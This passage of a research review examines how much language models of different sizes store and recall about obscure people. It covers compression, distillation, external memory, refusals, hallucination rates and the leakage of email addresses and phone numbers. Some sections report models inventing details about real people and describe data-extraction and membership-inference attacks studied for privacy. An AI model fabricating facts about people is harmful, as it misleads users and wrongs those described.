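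| Altered copy | Worth, in exact copies |
|---|---|
| 10 of 100 tokens replaced | 0.60–0.65 |
| 50 of 100 tokens replaced | 0.13–0.19 |
| Reworded by another language model | 0.13–0.34 |

Both of Lee and colleagues' methods can miss a copy with a tenth of its tokens replaced. If the changes fall on every tenth word of a 100-word text, no stretch of 50 tokens stays intact, and the Jaccard similarity J is about 0.3. Neither MinHash setting would be likely to match the two texts, yet the altered copy would count for more than half as much as an exact one. If 50 websites each carried such a version of one page and none were removed, together they would count for as much as about 30 exact copies.

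Rewordings contributed much less, and most of their effect seemed to come from the words they still shared with the original. Imperial College London's *AI models may retain and expose sensitive personal data despite industry safeguards* (2026), a summary from the researchers' university, says that modified or reworded text can contribute nearly as much as exact copies, which is fair for lightly edited text but not for rewordings. Varied pages may still teach many facts despite the low values for rewordings, because Shilov and colleagues measured memory of one particular passage. Tests of Hubble's models showed that rewordings can make facts easier to recall from a name.

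Similarity of meaning may matter more in larger models. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (2026) reports that as models become more capable, two texts with the same meaning change a model's parameters in increasingly similar ways, as exact copies would. Shilov and colleagues acknowledge that their results might differ for larger models trained from scratch.

To see how many altered copies survive in practice, Shilov and colleagues searched a 5% sample of SlimPajama for text resembling 100 passages that each occurred about 1,000 times. They estimated that the whole corpus contained roughly 4,000 more versions of each passage that differed by no more than 14 edits. Deleting every repeated 50-token stretch would still leave about 2,500 versions within 20 edits. Some of this text came from a series of Wikipedia articles about French communes, which share a template and differ in the name and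 a few other details.

Later studies also report that duplicates remain after deduplication. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) notes that even aggressively deduplicated corpora contain near-duplicates and reworded templates. *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2026) points out that methods that compare whole documents struggle to remove repeated parts without also removing text unique to each page.

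Passages that occur 1,000 times are mostly unlike anything written about a little-known person, so these counts don't show how many altered copies of a typical biography remain. A little-known person is more likely to appear in a reprinted news story. Lee and colleagues found the same article on several news sites with slightly different formatting. In one pair, only the opening differed, with one version starting with the name of a town and the other with the name of the news agency. The methods described here should catch a long story with such a small change. They are more likely to miss a story that each newspaper has shortened and edited throughout, so many repeated mentions of the people in it would remain in the training data.

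## What happens to rare people when a model is compressed or its facts are stored outside it?

Developers make many small models by compressing larger ones. A model trained at a small size never stores most facts about rare people, but a large model may have stored them before compression, and some may survive it.

Developers shrink models in three main ways. Quantisation keeps every parameter but stores each one with fewer bits. Pruning removes parameters. Distillation trains a new, smaller model (the student) to imitate the outputs of a large one (the teacher). A different approach is to store rare facts outside the main model.

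### Fewer bits per parameter

Models usually store each parameter in 16 bits of memory. Quantisation reduces this by rounding each parameter to one of 256 values, which takes 8 bits, or one of 16 values, which takes 4. An 8-billion-parameter model then takes up 8 or 4 gigabytes instead of 16.

Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on invented biographies and then quantised them. At 8 bits per parameter, even the models at their capacity limit still stored the full 2 bits of knowledge per parameter. At 4 bits, they stored only about 0.7 bits of knowledge per parameter, which would reduce the number of people a one-billion-parameter model can hold from 42 million to about 15 million. Going from 8 bits to 4 halves the memory but loses about two thirds of the knowledge, so the 8-bit model holds more facts per gigabyte.

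In *Linger and Lose*, Paudel and Sheshappanavar (2026) ran a similar test on models with up to 50 million parameters, and also trained some models at low precision from the start. The table shows how many bits of knowledge per parameter a 25-million-parameter model stored. The second column uses the best quantisation method they tried.

| Memory per parameter | Quantised after training | Trained at this precision, standard schedule | Trained at this precision, improved schedule |
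|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | – | 1.72 | 1.64 |
| 8 bits | 1.71 | 1.59 | 1.68 |
| 4 bits | 0.17 | 1.00 | 1.23 |
| 3 bits | 0 | 0.55 | 0.90 |
| 1.6 bits (three values) | 0 | 0.16 | 0.41 |

Quantising to 4 bits after training did even more damage here than in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment, perhaps because the models were smaller. Training at 4 bits from the start preserved most of the capacity. The improved schedule keeps the training steps large until the last tenth of training and then shrinks them quickly.

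The 0.16 in the last row may exaggerate the loss of knowledge. On the standard schedule, the three-value models learned many facts and then appeared to lose most of them late in training. But in all 11 collapsed models that the researchers examined closely, the whole increase in prediction loss came from the month of birth, which the models had never learned to predict and now got wrong with extreme confidence. Because the capacity formula adds up the prediction loss on all of a person's attributes, an enormous loss on one can cancel out the measured capacity from another that the model still knows, such as the person's university. Paudel and Sheshappanavar leave open how much knowledge the models lost.

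Ordinary models seem to lose much less at 4 bits. In *Through a Compressed Lens*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested factual recall in three models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The 8-bit versions performed about as well as the originals. The 4-bit versions consistently lost some accuracy, though the researchers consider the loss modest. The smaller of the two Qwen models lost more than the larger one. Staufer found almost no loss at 4 bits in the tests on real people, but reports a sharp decline at 2 bits and 1 bit, without giving figures.

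The invented-biography models probably lost more because they had been trained to hold as many facts as they could, while real models recall far fewer facts than they have room for. The tests also differ, since a measurement in bits reflects every drop in the probability of the right answer, but an accuracy score changes only if a wrong answer becomes more likely than the right one. If the right answer is far more likely than any other, as it probably is for a famous person's birthplace, some rounding error shouldn't change the model's answer, but a fact that the model only just recalls could easily be lost.

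Quantisation should therefore damage a model's knowledge of rare people the most. Wang and colleagues similarly found that accuracy tended to fall more for kinds of fact that the original model knew imperfectly. It dropped notably for some relationships, including a person's father and mother. But neither they nor Staufer report separate results for famous and obscure people.

A quantised large model will probably still recall more little-known people than an unquantised small one that takes up the same memory. An 8-billion-parameter model at 4 bits per parameter and a 2-billion-parameter model at 16 bits both take up 4 gigabytes. Li's fitted line for obscure facts predicts scores of about 39% and 29% for models of these sizes, so quantisation would have to lower the larger model's score by about ten points to remove its advantage.

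### Removing parameters

The simplest form of pruning sets the parameters closest to zero to exactly zero, on the assumption that they matter least. Jin and colleagues reported in 2023 that shrinking a model harms its recall of facts from training before it harms its use of text supplied in the prompt. A pruned model might therefore lose a footballer's birthplace but still find it in an article the user pastes in.

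More recent studies have measured verbatim memorisation instead. In *Pruning as a Defense*, Gupta, Waghela and colleagues (2025) tested Pythia models on 5,000 passages from the models' training corpus. Pruning 35% to 45% of the 12-billion-parameter model reduced the share of passages it could reproduce from 2.2% to 1.4%. Pruning only the attention layers, which let a model draw on earlier tokens, reduced the share to 0.8% but made the model noticeably worse at predicting text.

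These figures are not very reliable. The unpruned 410-million-parameter model reproduced about 1.5% of passages in one set of measurements and 0.5% in another, even though its parameters were the same. That difference is larger than the average effect the paper reports for pruning this model.

Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026), in *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, removed whole attention heads, the separate units that make up an attention layer. They chose heads that a model could do without when predicting a set of Wikipedia articles. Removing 729 of the 1,200 heads in the largest GPT-2 reduced the number of training passages it could continue correctly for 32 tokens from 5,540 to 473, while its predictions on the Wikipedia text improved slightly. Removing the same number of heads at random reduced the number of passages even further, but left the model barely able to predict text.

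Neither study measured recall of facts about people, and verbatim tests are a poor substitute because the model has to get every token of a passage right. If it picks the right token 99.9% of the time, it will complete 32 tokens in a row about 97% of the time. If pruning lowers that to 95% per token, it will succeed only 19% of the time, but it will still get a birthplace of one or two tokens right at least 90% of the time. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro cite earlier work that locates much of a model's factual knowledge in its feed-forward layers, which they did not prune, so many facts may have survived.

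### Learning from a larger model

In soft distillation, the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token at each position in a text. In hard distillation, the student trains on text that the teacher has generated.

Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, measured how much verbatim memorisation passes from teacher to student. They trained a 12-billion-parameter Pythia teacher further on a million web passages, then used the same passages to distil it into a 1.4-billion-parameter student. For comparison, they trained another 1.4-billion-parameter model on the passages without the teacher. The teacher reproduced 0.33% of the passages, the comparison model 0.17% and the student 0.07%.

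The soft-distilled student memorised only 18 of the 1,955 passages that the teacher had memorised and the ordinary small model had not. The hard-distilled student memorised 50. Almost all the passages that the soft-distilled student memorised were also memorised by the teacher and the ordinary small model, and these were mostly repetitive text that is easy to compress. Borkar and colleagues suggest that ordinary training forces a small model to give high probability to the exact next word, while distillation lets it stay uncertain about passages it lacks the capacity to learn.

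The student saw all the passages itself, so this experiment can't show whether a student can learn things from its teacher that are missing from its own training text. *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data* (Behrens and Zdeborová, 2025) shows that it can. They had teachers memorise random data, then trained students on the teachers' probabilities for only part of it. The students still learned something about the rest, and in some cases recovered all of it. A student may therefore learn about a person whose pages were deleted from its training text if the teacher has memorised them, although random data is very different from biographies.

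Developers can reduce the work of training a small model on the predictions of a larger "teacher" model by keeping only the teacher's most probable tokens at each position. *Sparse Logit Sampling* (2025) points out that this discards the correct token whenever the teacher assigns it a low probability. An obscure person's birthplace could easily be such a token.

He, Yen and colleagues (2026) found that distillation's effect on factual recall depends on when in training it happens. In *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall*, they distilled larger OLMo models into students with 1 billion parameters. Moderate distillation improved both reasoning and recall of trivia when the student started with random parameters. If the student had already trained on 4 trillion tokens, distillation still improved its reasoning, but the student learned fewer facts than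 with ordinary training.

He and colleagues explain this by how sure the teacher is of each answer. They sorted the trivia questions into five groups by the teacher's certainty. After 4 trillion tokens of ordinary training, the student could already produce the first token of the answer to 67% of the questions in the most certain group, but only 5% in the least certain. Most of the facts it still had to learn were therefore those the teacher was least sure about. For those facts, replacing half of the ordinary loss with distillation roughly halved how strongly training pushed the student towards the right answer. A method that uses distillation only where the teacher is confident, and ordinary training elsewhere, kept about 97% of the recall that ordinary training achieves.

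The researchers did not sort the questions by how well known their subjects are. But teacher models probably have low confidence in their answers about most little-known people, so a student model would gain little from imitating those answers.

Even a teacher that knows a fact well may fail to pass it on. Tang and Yang (2026), in *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge*, studied a popular method in which the student writes its own answers and the teacher supplies probabilities for each token. The outcome depends on how the training program measures the gap between the two models. With p(v) for the teacher's probability of token v and q(v) for the student's, the two options are

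forward KL = sum over all tokens of p(v) × ln[p(v) ÷ q(v)]

reverse KL = sum over all tokens of q(v) × ln[q(v) ÷ p(v)]

Forward KL weights each token by the teacher's probability, so it heavily penalises a student that gives almost no probability to an answer the teacher rates as likely. Reverse KL weights each token by the student's own probability instead, so the same error adds almost nothing to the loss.

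Suppose the teacher gives the right birthplace a probability of 0.9 and the student gives it 0.001, and both spread the rest over the wrong towns in the same proportions. Training changes the student's score for each town, which determines the town's probability. The slope of the loss with respect to the right town's score sets how strongly training raises that score. The size of this slope is 0.899 with forward KL and about 0.009 with reverse KL, so reverse KL pushes the student towards the right answer about a hundred times more weakly.

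Tang and Yang tested this with arbitrary facts that a model can only memorise, such as which digit goes with a given pair of digits. With reverse KL, students correctly answered an average of 13% of questions about the teacher's new facts. Switching to forward KL raised the score from 11% to 54% for one model and from 33% to 94% for another. The students were the same size as their teachers, so a lack of capacity can't explain the failures.

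They also tried reverse KL on 809 real questions about recent facts. The teacher answered 85% correctly, but the student's score fell from 11.3% to 9.6%. The same method raised another student's score in competition mathematics from 17.4% to 23.9%. A distilled model may therefore reason much better than expected for its size without gaining knowledge of any more people.

### Memory blocks that load when needed

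Developers can move rare facts out of the main model instead of compressing them. *Pretraining with hierarchical memories* (Pouransari, Grangier and colleagues, 2025) describes a design from Apple that combines a small model that runs all the time with a large bank of extra parameters that stay in storage until a question requires them.

The researchers first sorted 3.2 billion web documents by subject into 16 groups, then divided each group into 16 smaller ones, and so on for four levels. In the main experiments, every group in the first three levels has its own block of parameters. For each question, a program finds the closest group at each of these levels, loads the three matching blocks and adds them to the model's feed-forward layers.

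Training uses the same procedure, so a block changes only when the model trains on documents from its own group. Ordinary small models lose rare facts partly because training on unrelated text overwrites them, and this method should protect against that. The table shows average scores on seven tests that require specific knowledge.

| Main model | Parameters loaded per question | Parameters in the bank | Score without memory (%) | Score with memory (%) |
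|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 18 million | 4.6 billion | 34.1 | 40.3 |
| 410 million | 50 million | 12.7 billion | 40.9 | 45.9 |
| 1.4 billion | 153 million | 21.1 billion | 49.7 | 54.9 |

The models with memory were trained on twice as much text, but the extra training explains little of the gain. Doubling the training of the ordinary 410-million-parameter model raised its score to only 41.1%.

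With its memory bank, the smallest model nearly matched an ordinary model with 410 million parameters. However, the bank alone is 11 times larger than the ordinary model. The design saves computation and fast memory, but it does not store facts in fewer parameters.

Adding memory helped most with rare facts in a test on the atomic numbers of chemical elements. For the 20% of elements that the training documents mention least often, the ordinary 1.4-billion-parameter model answered 17% correctly, and the version with memory answered 83% correctly. This is encouraging, but each group has only about 24 elements, and web pages mention even an obscure element far more often than they mention a typical dentist.

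Pouransari and colleagues also suggest that developers could remove information by deleting blocks. When they cut off access to the best-matching sixteenth of the bank, a model's accuracy on atomic numbers fell from 70% to 20%.

This method is much too coarse for deleting one person. The third level has 4,096 groups, so each of its blocks covers about 780,000 documents on average. Deleting the block that covers a footballer would also damage the model's knowledge of everyone else in those documents. Some knowledge of the footballer might also remain, because the main model and the higher-level blocks train on the same documents.

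### Looking facts up in a database

In *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025) stored individual facts in an ordinary database. They used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to mark facts in a 3-billion-token Wikipedia corpus and turn them into 54.6 million triples of entity, relation and value. They then inserted a lookup before each marked fact in the training text. For example, a sentence about Napoleon's birth contains a query for his place of birth, followed by the answer, Ajaccio.

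The new model trains on this text, but the training program leaves the returned answer out of the loss, so the model learns to write the query without being trained to produce the answer from memory. In use, when the model needs a fact, it writes a query, and a program inserts the value from the closest matching entry.

On the *FActScore* biography test, a 382-million-parameter model with the database scored 31.9%, compared with 14.0% for the same design trained on the same text without lookups. Llama 2, with 7 billion parameters, scored 34.0%. The comparison with Llama 2 somewhat favors the smaller model, which trained only on Wikipedia, because the test checks claims against Wikipedia. The database helped much less when the models had to complete short factual statements. The first token was right in 34.6% of answers with the database and 34.5% without it, compared with 44.4% for Llama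 2.

A database should be especially useful for little-known people, because it can store a fact that appears only once. Zhao and colleagues report only overall scores, so they do not show whether rare people gained more than famous ones. The database identifies people by name and accepts approximate matches, so a query about one Dick Hanley could return the birth date of the other.

Deleting one person's facts is far easier in this design than in an ordinary model. The researchers tested deletion on TOFU, a standard set of questions about invented authors. After they removed some authors' entries, a statistical test could not distinguish the model from one that had never learned about those authors. The edited model kept its knowledge of the other authors, and deletion required no further training.

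Removing only the entries filed under the dentist's name might not delete every fact about the dentist. The name may also appear in other people's entries, for example as someone's spouse. If the marking program missed a sentence about the dentist, the model would have trained on it in the ordinary way and might have stored the fact in its parameters, which deleting database entries doesn't change.

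## When a model cannot describe a person, is the knowledge missing or out of reach?

A model that can't name a footballer's birthplace may never have stored it, or may have stored it but be unable to produce it in answer to that question. Both failures lower a recall score equally, although they have different remedies. Adding a missing fact takes a larger model or more training text, while a different prompt may be enough to bring out a stored one. A low score therefore doesn't prove that a model contains nothing about someone.

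### Testing for a stored fact

Google's *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* tries to distinguish facts a model lacks from facts it has stored but cannot recall. The researchers took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and wrote ten questions about each. One fact is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of another band, Friends Again.

To test whether a model has stored this fact, the researchers give it the start of the Wikipedia article, cut off just before Paterson's name, and ask it to continue. They also give it the same text followed by a question asking for the bassist's name. The fact counts as stored if the model succeeds at either task. The model probably trained on this article, so the article's wording should be a strong cue.

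To find out whether the model knows the fact, they remove the article and ask four questions. Two ask who the bassist was. The other two, called reverse questions, ask which band Paterson formed with the three others. The model has to pass all four. It answers each question eight times, and its grade is

g = correct answers ÷ (correct answers + wrong answers)

A grade above 0.5 is a pass. Refusals don't count in the grade, so cautious models lose little by refusing.

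The researchers tested 13 models from Google and OpenAI, with and without step-by-step reasoning. They always ran the storage test without reasoning, so that a model could not work out a fact it had not stored. The table shows seven of the models. The third column of figures counts the facts that a model knew either with or without reasoning. The last column is the number of facts recalled without reasoning divided by the number stored.

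| Model | Stored (%) | Known without reasoning (%) | Known with or without reasoning (%) | Share of stored facts recalled without reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 14.3 | 1.0 | 1.9 | 6 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 42.9 | 10.5 | 14.6 | 24 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 63.8 | 23.8 | 32.1 | 37 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4 | 36.8 | 45.8 | 47 |
| GPT-5-mini | 82.8 | 43.8 | 67.3 | 53 |
| GPT-5 | 95.3 | 61.8 | 84.1 | 65 |
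| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1 | 72.4 | 87.7 | 74 |

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored nearly all the facts, but without reasoning they failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them.

The gap looks larger than it is because the storage test is easier to pass. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of passing any question, with or without the article. If the results were independent, it would pass at least one of two questions 96% of the time (1 − 0.2²) but all four only 41% of the time (0.8⁴). Real results are not independent, which makes the effect smaller but doesn't eliminate it.

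Reverse questions also account for much of the gap. GPT-5 passed both ordinary questions for 82.9% of the facts it had stored, and both reverse questions for 74%. Someone who asks who the bassist was would therefore miss about 17% of the stored facts rather than 35%. When the researchers gave the models four answers to choose from, reverse questions were no harder than ordinary ones. This suggests that the models had stored the link between Paterson and the band but could not always produce the band's name.

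The article text can also help a model guess. The researchers used another model to remove facts that seemed guessable, but a typical extract still contains about 100 words of clues. Running the same test on invented bands would show how often a model can guess correctly from the clues alone. Guessing matters most for the smallest Gemma, because even a few lucky guesses would make up a large part of its 14.3%.

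### Smaller models and rarer subjects

As Gemma models grew from 1 to 27 billion parameters, the share of stored facts they could recall without reasoning rose from 6% to 47%, which suggests that recall improves with size. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* concludes instead that larger models store more but do not necessarily recall better. It counts recall failures as a share of all facts rather than of stored facts. That share rose from 13% to 32% even when the models could reason, partly because the larger models had stored many more facts that they could fail to recall.

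Small models are missing most of the knowledge. The 1-billion-parameter Gemma had not stored 85% of the facts and had no other knowledge of them. This fits the capacity account, in which a small model devotes no capacity to facts below a certain frequency.

The researchers also compared rare facts, taken from the least-viewed fifth of the Wikipedia pages, with popular facts from the most-viewed fifth. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones. Without reasoning, it recalled 63.3% of the rare facts it had stored and 84.6% of the popular ones, so it could recall about 60% of all the rare facts and 84% of all the popular ones. Storing rare facts as often as popular ones would raise the 60% by only 3 points, while recalling the stored ones as reliably as popular ones would raise it by 20.

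This pattern did not hold for the three smallest Gemma models. The 4-billion-parameter version, for example, had stored far fewer rare facts than popular ones. Facts about rare subjects are thus mostly missing from small models, while large models have stored many of them but often fail to recall them.

This conclusion applies only to subjects with a Wikipedia page, and the researchers chose facts that even small models were likely to have stored. The Google study is therefore not evidence that a frontier model has stored the birthplace of a little-known person, such as a retired dentist. In Li's hardest tier, which includes computer scientists with few citations, even the best closed models failed most of the questions.

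The Google researchers suggest that a model can store a fact it can't recall because recall stays tied to the conditions in which the model learned the fact. Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments support this, since models trained on a single fixed biography of each person stored the facts but could hardly use them to answer questions. A model is in much the same position with a musician whose history appears only in one article and its copies. However, the exact wording of the question seems to matter little. The Google researchers compared formal and conversational versions of their questions in 104 statistical tests and found no significant difference.

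### What reasoning adds

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* reports that in models trained to reason, reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the stored facts that the model could not recall directly. It helped with far fewer of the facts that the model had not stored. A model asked where Oasis first performed might begin by writing about the band's early years in Manchester, and this text acts as a cue, much as the Wikipedia extract does.

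Reasoning could also help by varying the answers, so that one of the eight is more likely to be right by luck. The researchers ruled this out as the main cause of the improvement in models trained to reason, because those models' answers became more consistently correct. The larger Gemma models, which reasoned only because of the prompt, gave at least one right answer more often but were consistently right less often. Small models that aren't trained to reason may therefore gain little reliable knowledge from reasoning.

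Reasoning helped most with rare facts: it raised Gemini 3 Pro's recall of stored facts by 20.1 points for rare facts and 11.3 points for popular ones.

Li found a much smaller benefit. Across 30 pairs of models, each tested with and without reasoning, scores rose by an average of 2.3 points. They rose in 18 pairs, but if reasoning made no difference, 18 or more would still rise about 18% of the time. The gain was largest in the middle tiers, 3 and 4, and there was none in tier 7. Reasoning can't recover a fact that a model has not stored, so the lack of gain in tier 7 suggests that most of those facts are missing.

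Models varied widely around this average. DeepSeek V4 Pro gained 17.3 points overall, and its tier 6 score rose from 16.5% to 46.4%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost 11 points, which Li attributes mostly to more frequent refusals.

Both studies tested GPT-5. Reasoning raised its score from 75.8% to 76.5% in Li's test and from 61.8% to 84.1% in Google's. Part of the difference comes from the reverse questions, which gained most from reasoning and which Li did not ask. Google's method also counts a fact as known if the model knew it without reasoning, even if reasoning then led to a wrong answer, so reasoning can't lower the score. Li's result is probably the better guide to how much reasoning helps with an ordinary question about an obscure person.

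### Familiar and unfamiliar names

A model may refuse a question because it does not recognise the name, and researchers can detect whether it does from its activations, the long lists of numbers it computes as it processes text. Gottesman and Geva (2024), in *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token*, trained a simple classifier on the activations for a subject's name. Before the model had written anything, the classifier predicted how accurately the model would answer questions about that subject.

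In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) also changed the activations. In Google's Gemma 2 models, they found patterns that were active for names the model could give correct facts about, and others for names it could not. When they strengthened the "unknown" pattern, the model refused questions about well-known subjects. Strengthening the "known" pattern made it invent details about unfamiliar subjects it would otherwise have declined to discuss. This is good evidence that these patterns affect whether the model refuses.

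Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) describes a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model declines to answer by default, and a familiar name switches that default off. The mechanism can fail when the model recognises a name but lacks the requested fact. When researchers asked it to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it named one he did not write.

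The same failure seems likely for people whose names appear far more often than any facts about them. Five hundred match reports could make a footballer's name familiar enough to stop the model from refusing to answer, even if it never learned the player's birthplace from the two pages that give it.

### When refusals hide knowledge

Developers often train models to refuse when they are unsure, which can make a model seem to know less than its predecessor. In Li's test, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 51.1%, while the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6%. Of the tier 5 questions, the newer model refused 85% and the older one 15%. The newer model is unlikely to have lost so much knowledge, but Li acknowledges that the older model's answers can't prove that the newer one still has it.

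Refusals don't always hide much knowledge. When Amatya and colleagues trained a cautious Llama model to answer every question, its score barely rose. A refusal can only hide a fact that the model has stored, and larger models tend to store more facts, so a low score from a large, cautious model is harder to interpret than the same score from a small one.

The scoring rule makes the problem worse. Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that compares AI models, argues that not penalising wrong answers encourages models and their developers to attempt every question. Neither Li's revised scores nor the PopQA scores penalise wrong answers, so both somewhat favour models that guess.

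### How often models guess

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced a test that measures guessing directly. Its 6,000 questions cover 42 topics in areas such as law, health and software engineering. Artificial Analysis, which runs the test, reports what it calls the hallucination rate:

rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partly correct answers + questions not attempted)

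The rate covers only the questions that a model did not answer correctly. If a model answers 70% of questions correctly and has a rate of 50%, it gives wrong answers to 15% of all questions (0.5 × 30%).

Leading models differ greatly on this measure. For the newest version of the test, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists a rate of 4% for two Google models, Gemini 4 Argon and the medium-effort version of Gemini 4 Carbon. OpenAI's models have guessed far more often, but their rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, both at their highest effort setting, without any loss of accuracy (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

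The technology news site The Decoder reported that model size correlated strongly with accuracy in this test but not with the hallucination rate. Some very small models have among the lowest hallucination rates. LFM3-1.7B, with 1.7 billion parameters, has a rate of 8% on the current version of the test. On the previous version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* listed MiniCPM5-1B, with about 1 billion parameters, as having the lowest rate of all, 1%. These extreme cases show that a small model can avoid guessing, but they don't show that most small models do.

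### Asking a small model about an obscure person

Li measured much the same thing on more obscure subjects, using tiers 5 to 7. The table shows how often a model gave a wrong answer instead of refusing, as a share of the questions it failed to answer correctly.

| Models | Wrong answers as a share of failures (%) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini | 98–99 |
| Smaller Gemma models | 89–97 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 35 |
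| Claude models | 3–28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10 |
| GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano | 3–4 |

The smaller Gemma models almost always made something up, while the small GPT-5 models almost always refused. OpenAI's small models changed from one extreme to the other in a single generation, so training seems to matter more than size.

These rates combine people with museums, bridges and other subjects. The rate for people alone could be higher or lower, because the type of question affects how often models guess. Li found that models gave wrong answers to 37% to 47% of questions about founding years but less than 1% of those about capitals. Any year in the right range looks plausible, so models probably make the same kind of guess when asked for an obscure person's year of birth.

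If a small model and a large one guess equally readily, the small one will be wrong about obscure people much more often because it has fewer facts to recall. Suppose each gives a wrong answer to 90% of the questions it can't answer correctly. If the large one recalls 40% of the facts about a group of people and the small one 2%, the large one gives wrong answers to 54% of the questions and the small one to 88%. Such errors about real people have already led to legal complaints.

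Asking the same model again is a poor way to detect a fabrication. Li compared pairs of models on questions from tiers 5 and 6 that both got wrong. Versions built on the same parameters gave the same wrong answer 30% to 55% of the time. For models from different companies, the median rate was zero, although a few pairs agreed much more often. If two unrelated models name different birthplaces for the same footballer, at least one of them is wrong.

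## Does a small model expose less personal data?

Small models usually reproduce less personal data from their training text than large models do. Most of the difference comes from text that appeared many times in training, and part of it comes from large models being better at guessing. A small model can still expose people it has stored nothing about if its users train it further on private records or connect it to web search.

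### Completing training text

The influential 2022 paper *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* tested whether GPT-Neo models could continue passages from their training data word for word for 50 tokens. These open models have 125 million to 6 billion parameters and were trained on the Pile, a public corpus of about 800 gigabytes. The success rate rose linearly with the logarithms of model size, the number of copies of the passage in the training data, and prompt length. Each tenfold increase in model size added 19 percentage points. Lengthening the prompt from 50 to 450 tokens raised the largest model's rate from 33% to 65%.

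These rates are high because the researchers picked many heavily repeated passages. When they drew 1,000-token passages at random, the 6-billion-parameter model completed 7% of them and the 125-million-parameter model 4%. The largest GPT-2, which trained on a different corpus, completed 2%, so roughly that share is easy to guess. Subtracting that share leaves about 5% for the larger model and 2% for the smaller one, a difference of 3 percentage points for 48 times as many parameters.

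Size is a poor guide to how much training text a model reproduces when comparing different model families. Meta trained its OPT models on a deduplicated corpus that overlaps with the Pile. The 66-billion-parameter OPT reproduced a smaller share of the Pile than the smallest GPT-Neo did. The researchers could not tell whether this was due to careful data preparation or just a different selection of text.

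Few of those passages contain anything personal. In *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026) searched the Pile for email addresses, North American phone numbers and IP addresses (which identify devices on the internet). They checked a sample by hand and kept 483 genuine items. They gave six Pythia models up to 80 tokens of the text before each item and counted exact completions. The 6.9-billion-parameter model completed 13.6% of the items, and the 160-million-parameter model completed 2.7%. The table shows the reported percentages converted into numbers of items.

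| Model | Email addresses (of 214) | IP addresses (of 127) | Phone numbers (of 142) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 5 | 6 | 2 |
| Pythia-410M | 18 | 9 | 5 |
| Pythia-1B | 27 | 10 | 3 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 35 | 15 | 3 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 42 | 18 | 2 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 42 | 18 | 6 |

The counts for email and IP addresses rise steadily up to 2.8 billion parameters and then stop rising. Phone numbers show no trend, but each model had only two to six successes, too few to reliably show one. Partial matches were more common than full ones. The smallest model got the username (the part before the @ sign) right for 11% of the email addresses but completed only 2% in full.

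### Remembered or worked out from the prompt?

Unlike Subramani and colleagues, Luo and colleagues separated memory from guesses based on the prompt, using their measure of the overlap between prompt and target. Their models completed very few items even before any correction.

| Model | Email addresses completed (%) | Phone numbers completed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| mGPT2, 560 million parameters | 0.23 | 0.03 |
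| mGPT3, 1.3 billion | 0.75 | 0.19 |
| mGPT3, 13 billion | 1.08 | 0.23 |

The smallest model comes from a different family and covers more languages, so only the models in the last two rows can be fairly compared by size. The larger of those two has ten times as many parameters, but its rate for email addresses is less than 50% higher.

When Luo and colleagues kept only the prompts that revealed less than half of the target, the success rate fell almost to zero, but a few prompts still succeeded. The largest model completed one English phone number from a prompt that revealed only a fifth of it, which is hard to explain unless the model had memorized the number.

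Another test used 16,826 examples with email addresses that were not in the training corpus. At any level of overlap, the models recovered these unseen addresses about as often as the ones they had trained on. This is the best evidence that most of the apparent leakage was inference. When the prompt gave only a person's name, the models found the right email address in at most 0.06% of attempts, with no trend across model sizes. About 80% of those successes were Gmail addresses.

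A correctly guessed email address can harm someone as much as a memorized one, since a stranger can write to either. The difference matters for prevention, because deleting a dentist's page from the training data will not stop a model from guessing that the dentist's address is their name followed by a popular email provider.

Cues in the prompt can't explain every effect of size. In *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026), Pythia models received a generic prompt with no information about any particular person, and the researchers checked every email address in the output against the training data. The number of real addresses per run rose from 1 at 70 million parameters to 6 at 160 million, 88 at 410 million and 263 at 1.4 billion. Because these models differ only in size, this is good evidence that very small models reproduce fewer real addresses.

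The trend may not continue in larger models. In a similar test by Luo and colleagues, the 1.3-billion-parameter model produced 217 real email addresses, and the 13-billion-parameter model produced 140. Many of these addresses, such as those beginning "info@", did not belong to a particular person. Addresses that a model produces without any hint are also likely to be ones that appeared often in its training data.

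*Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found that small diffusion models, which generate text over several passes instead of strictly from left to right, leaked little personal data. Versions with 170 million and 629 million parameters reproduced no phone numbers and very few email addresses. A separate check showed that both had learned from the company emails used in the test, so failed training alone does not explain the low figures.

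Model size therefore still has a real effect, with the clearest evidence below about three billion parameters. The effect is strongest for repeated text. Models of every size tested so far seem very unlikely to reproduce exactly a phone number that appears on only one page.

### Telling whether a text was in the training data

In an attack called membership inference, the attacker tries to learn only whether a model was trained on a particular text. The answer reveals little if the text is a public web page, but if the training data came from a clinic's files, it could reveal that someone was a patient there.

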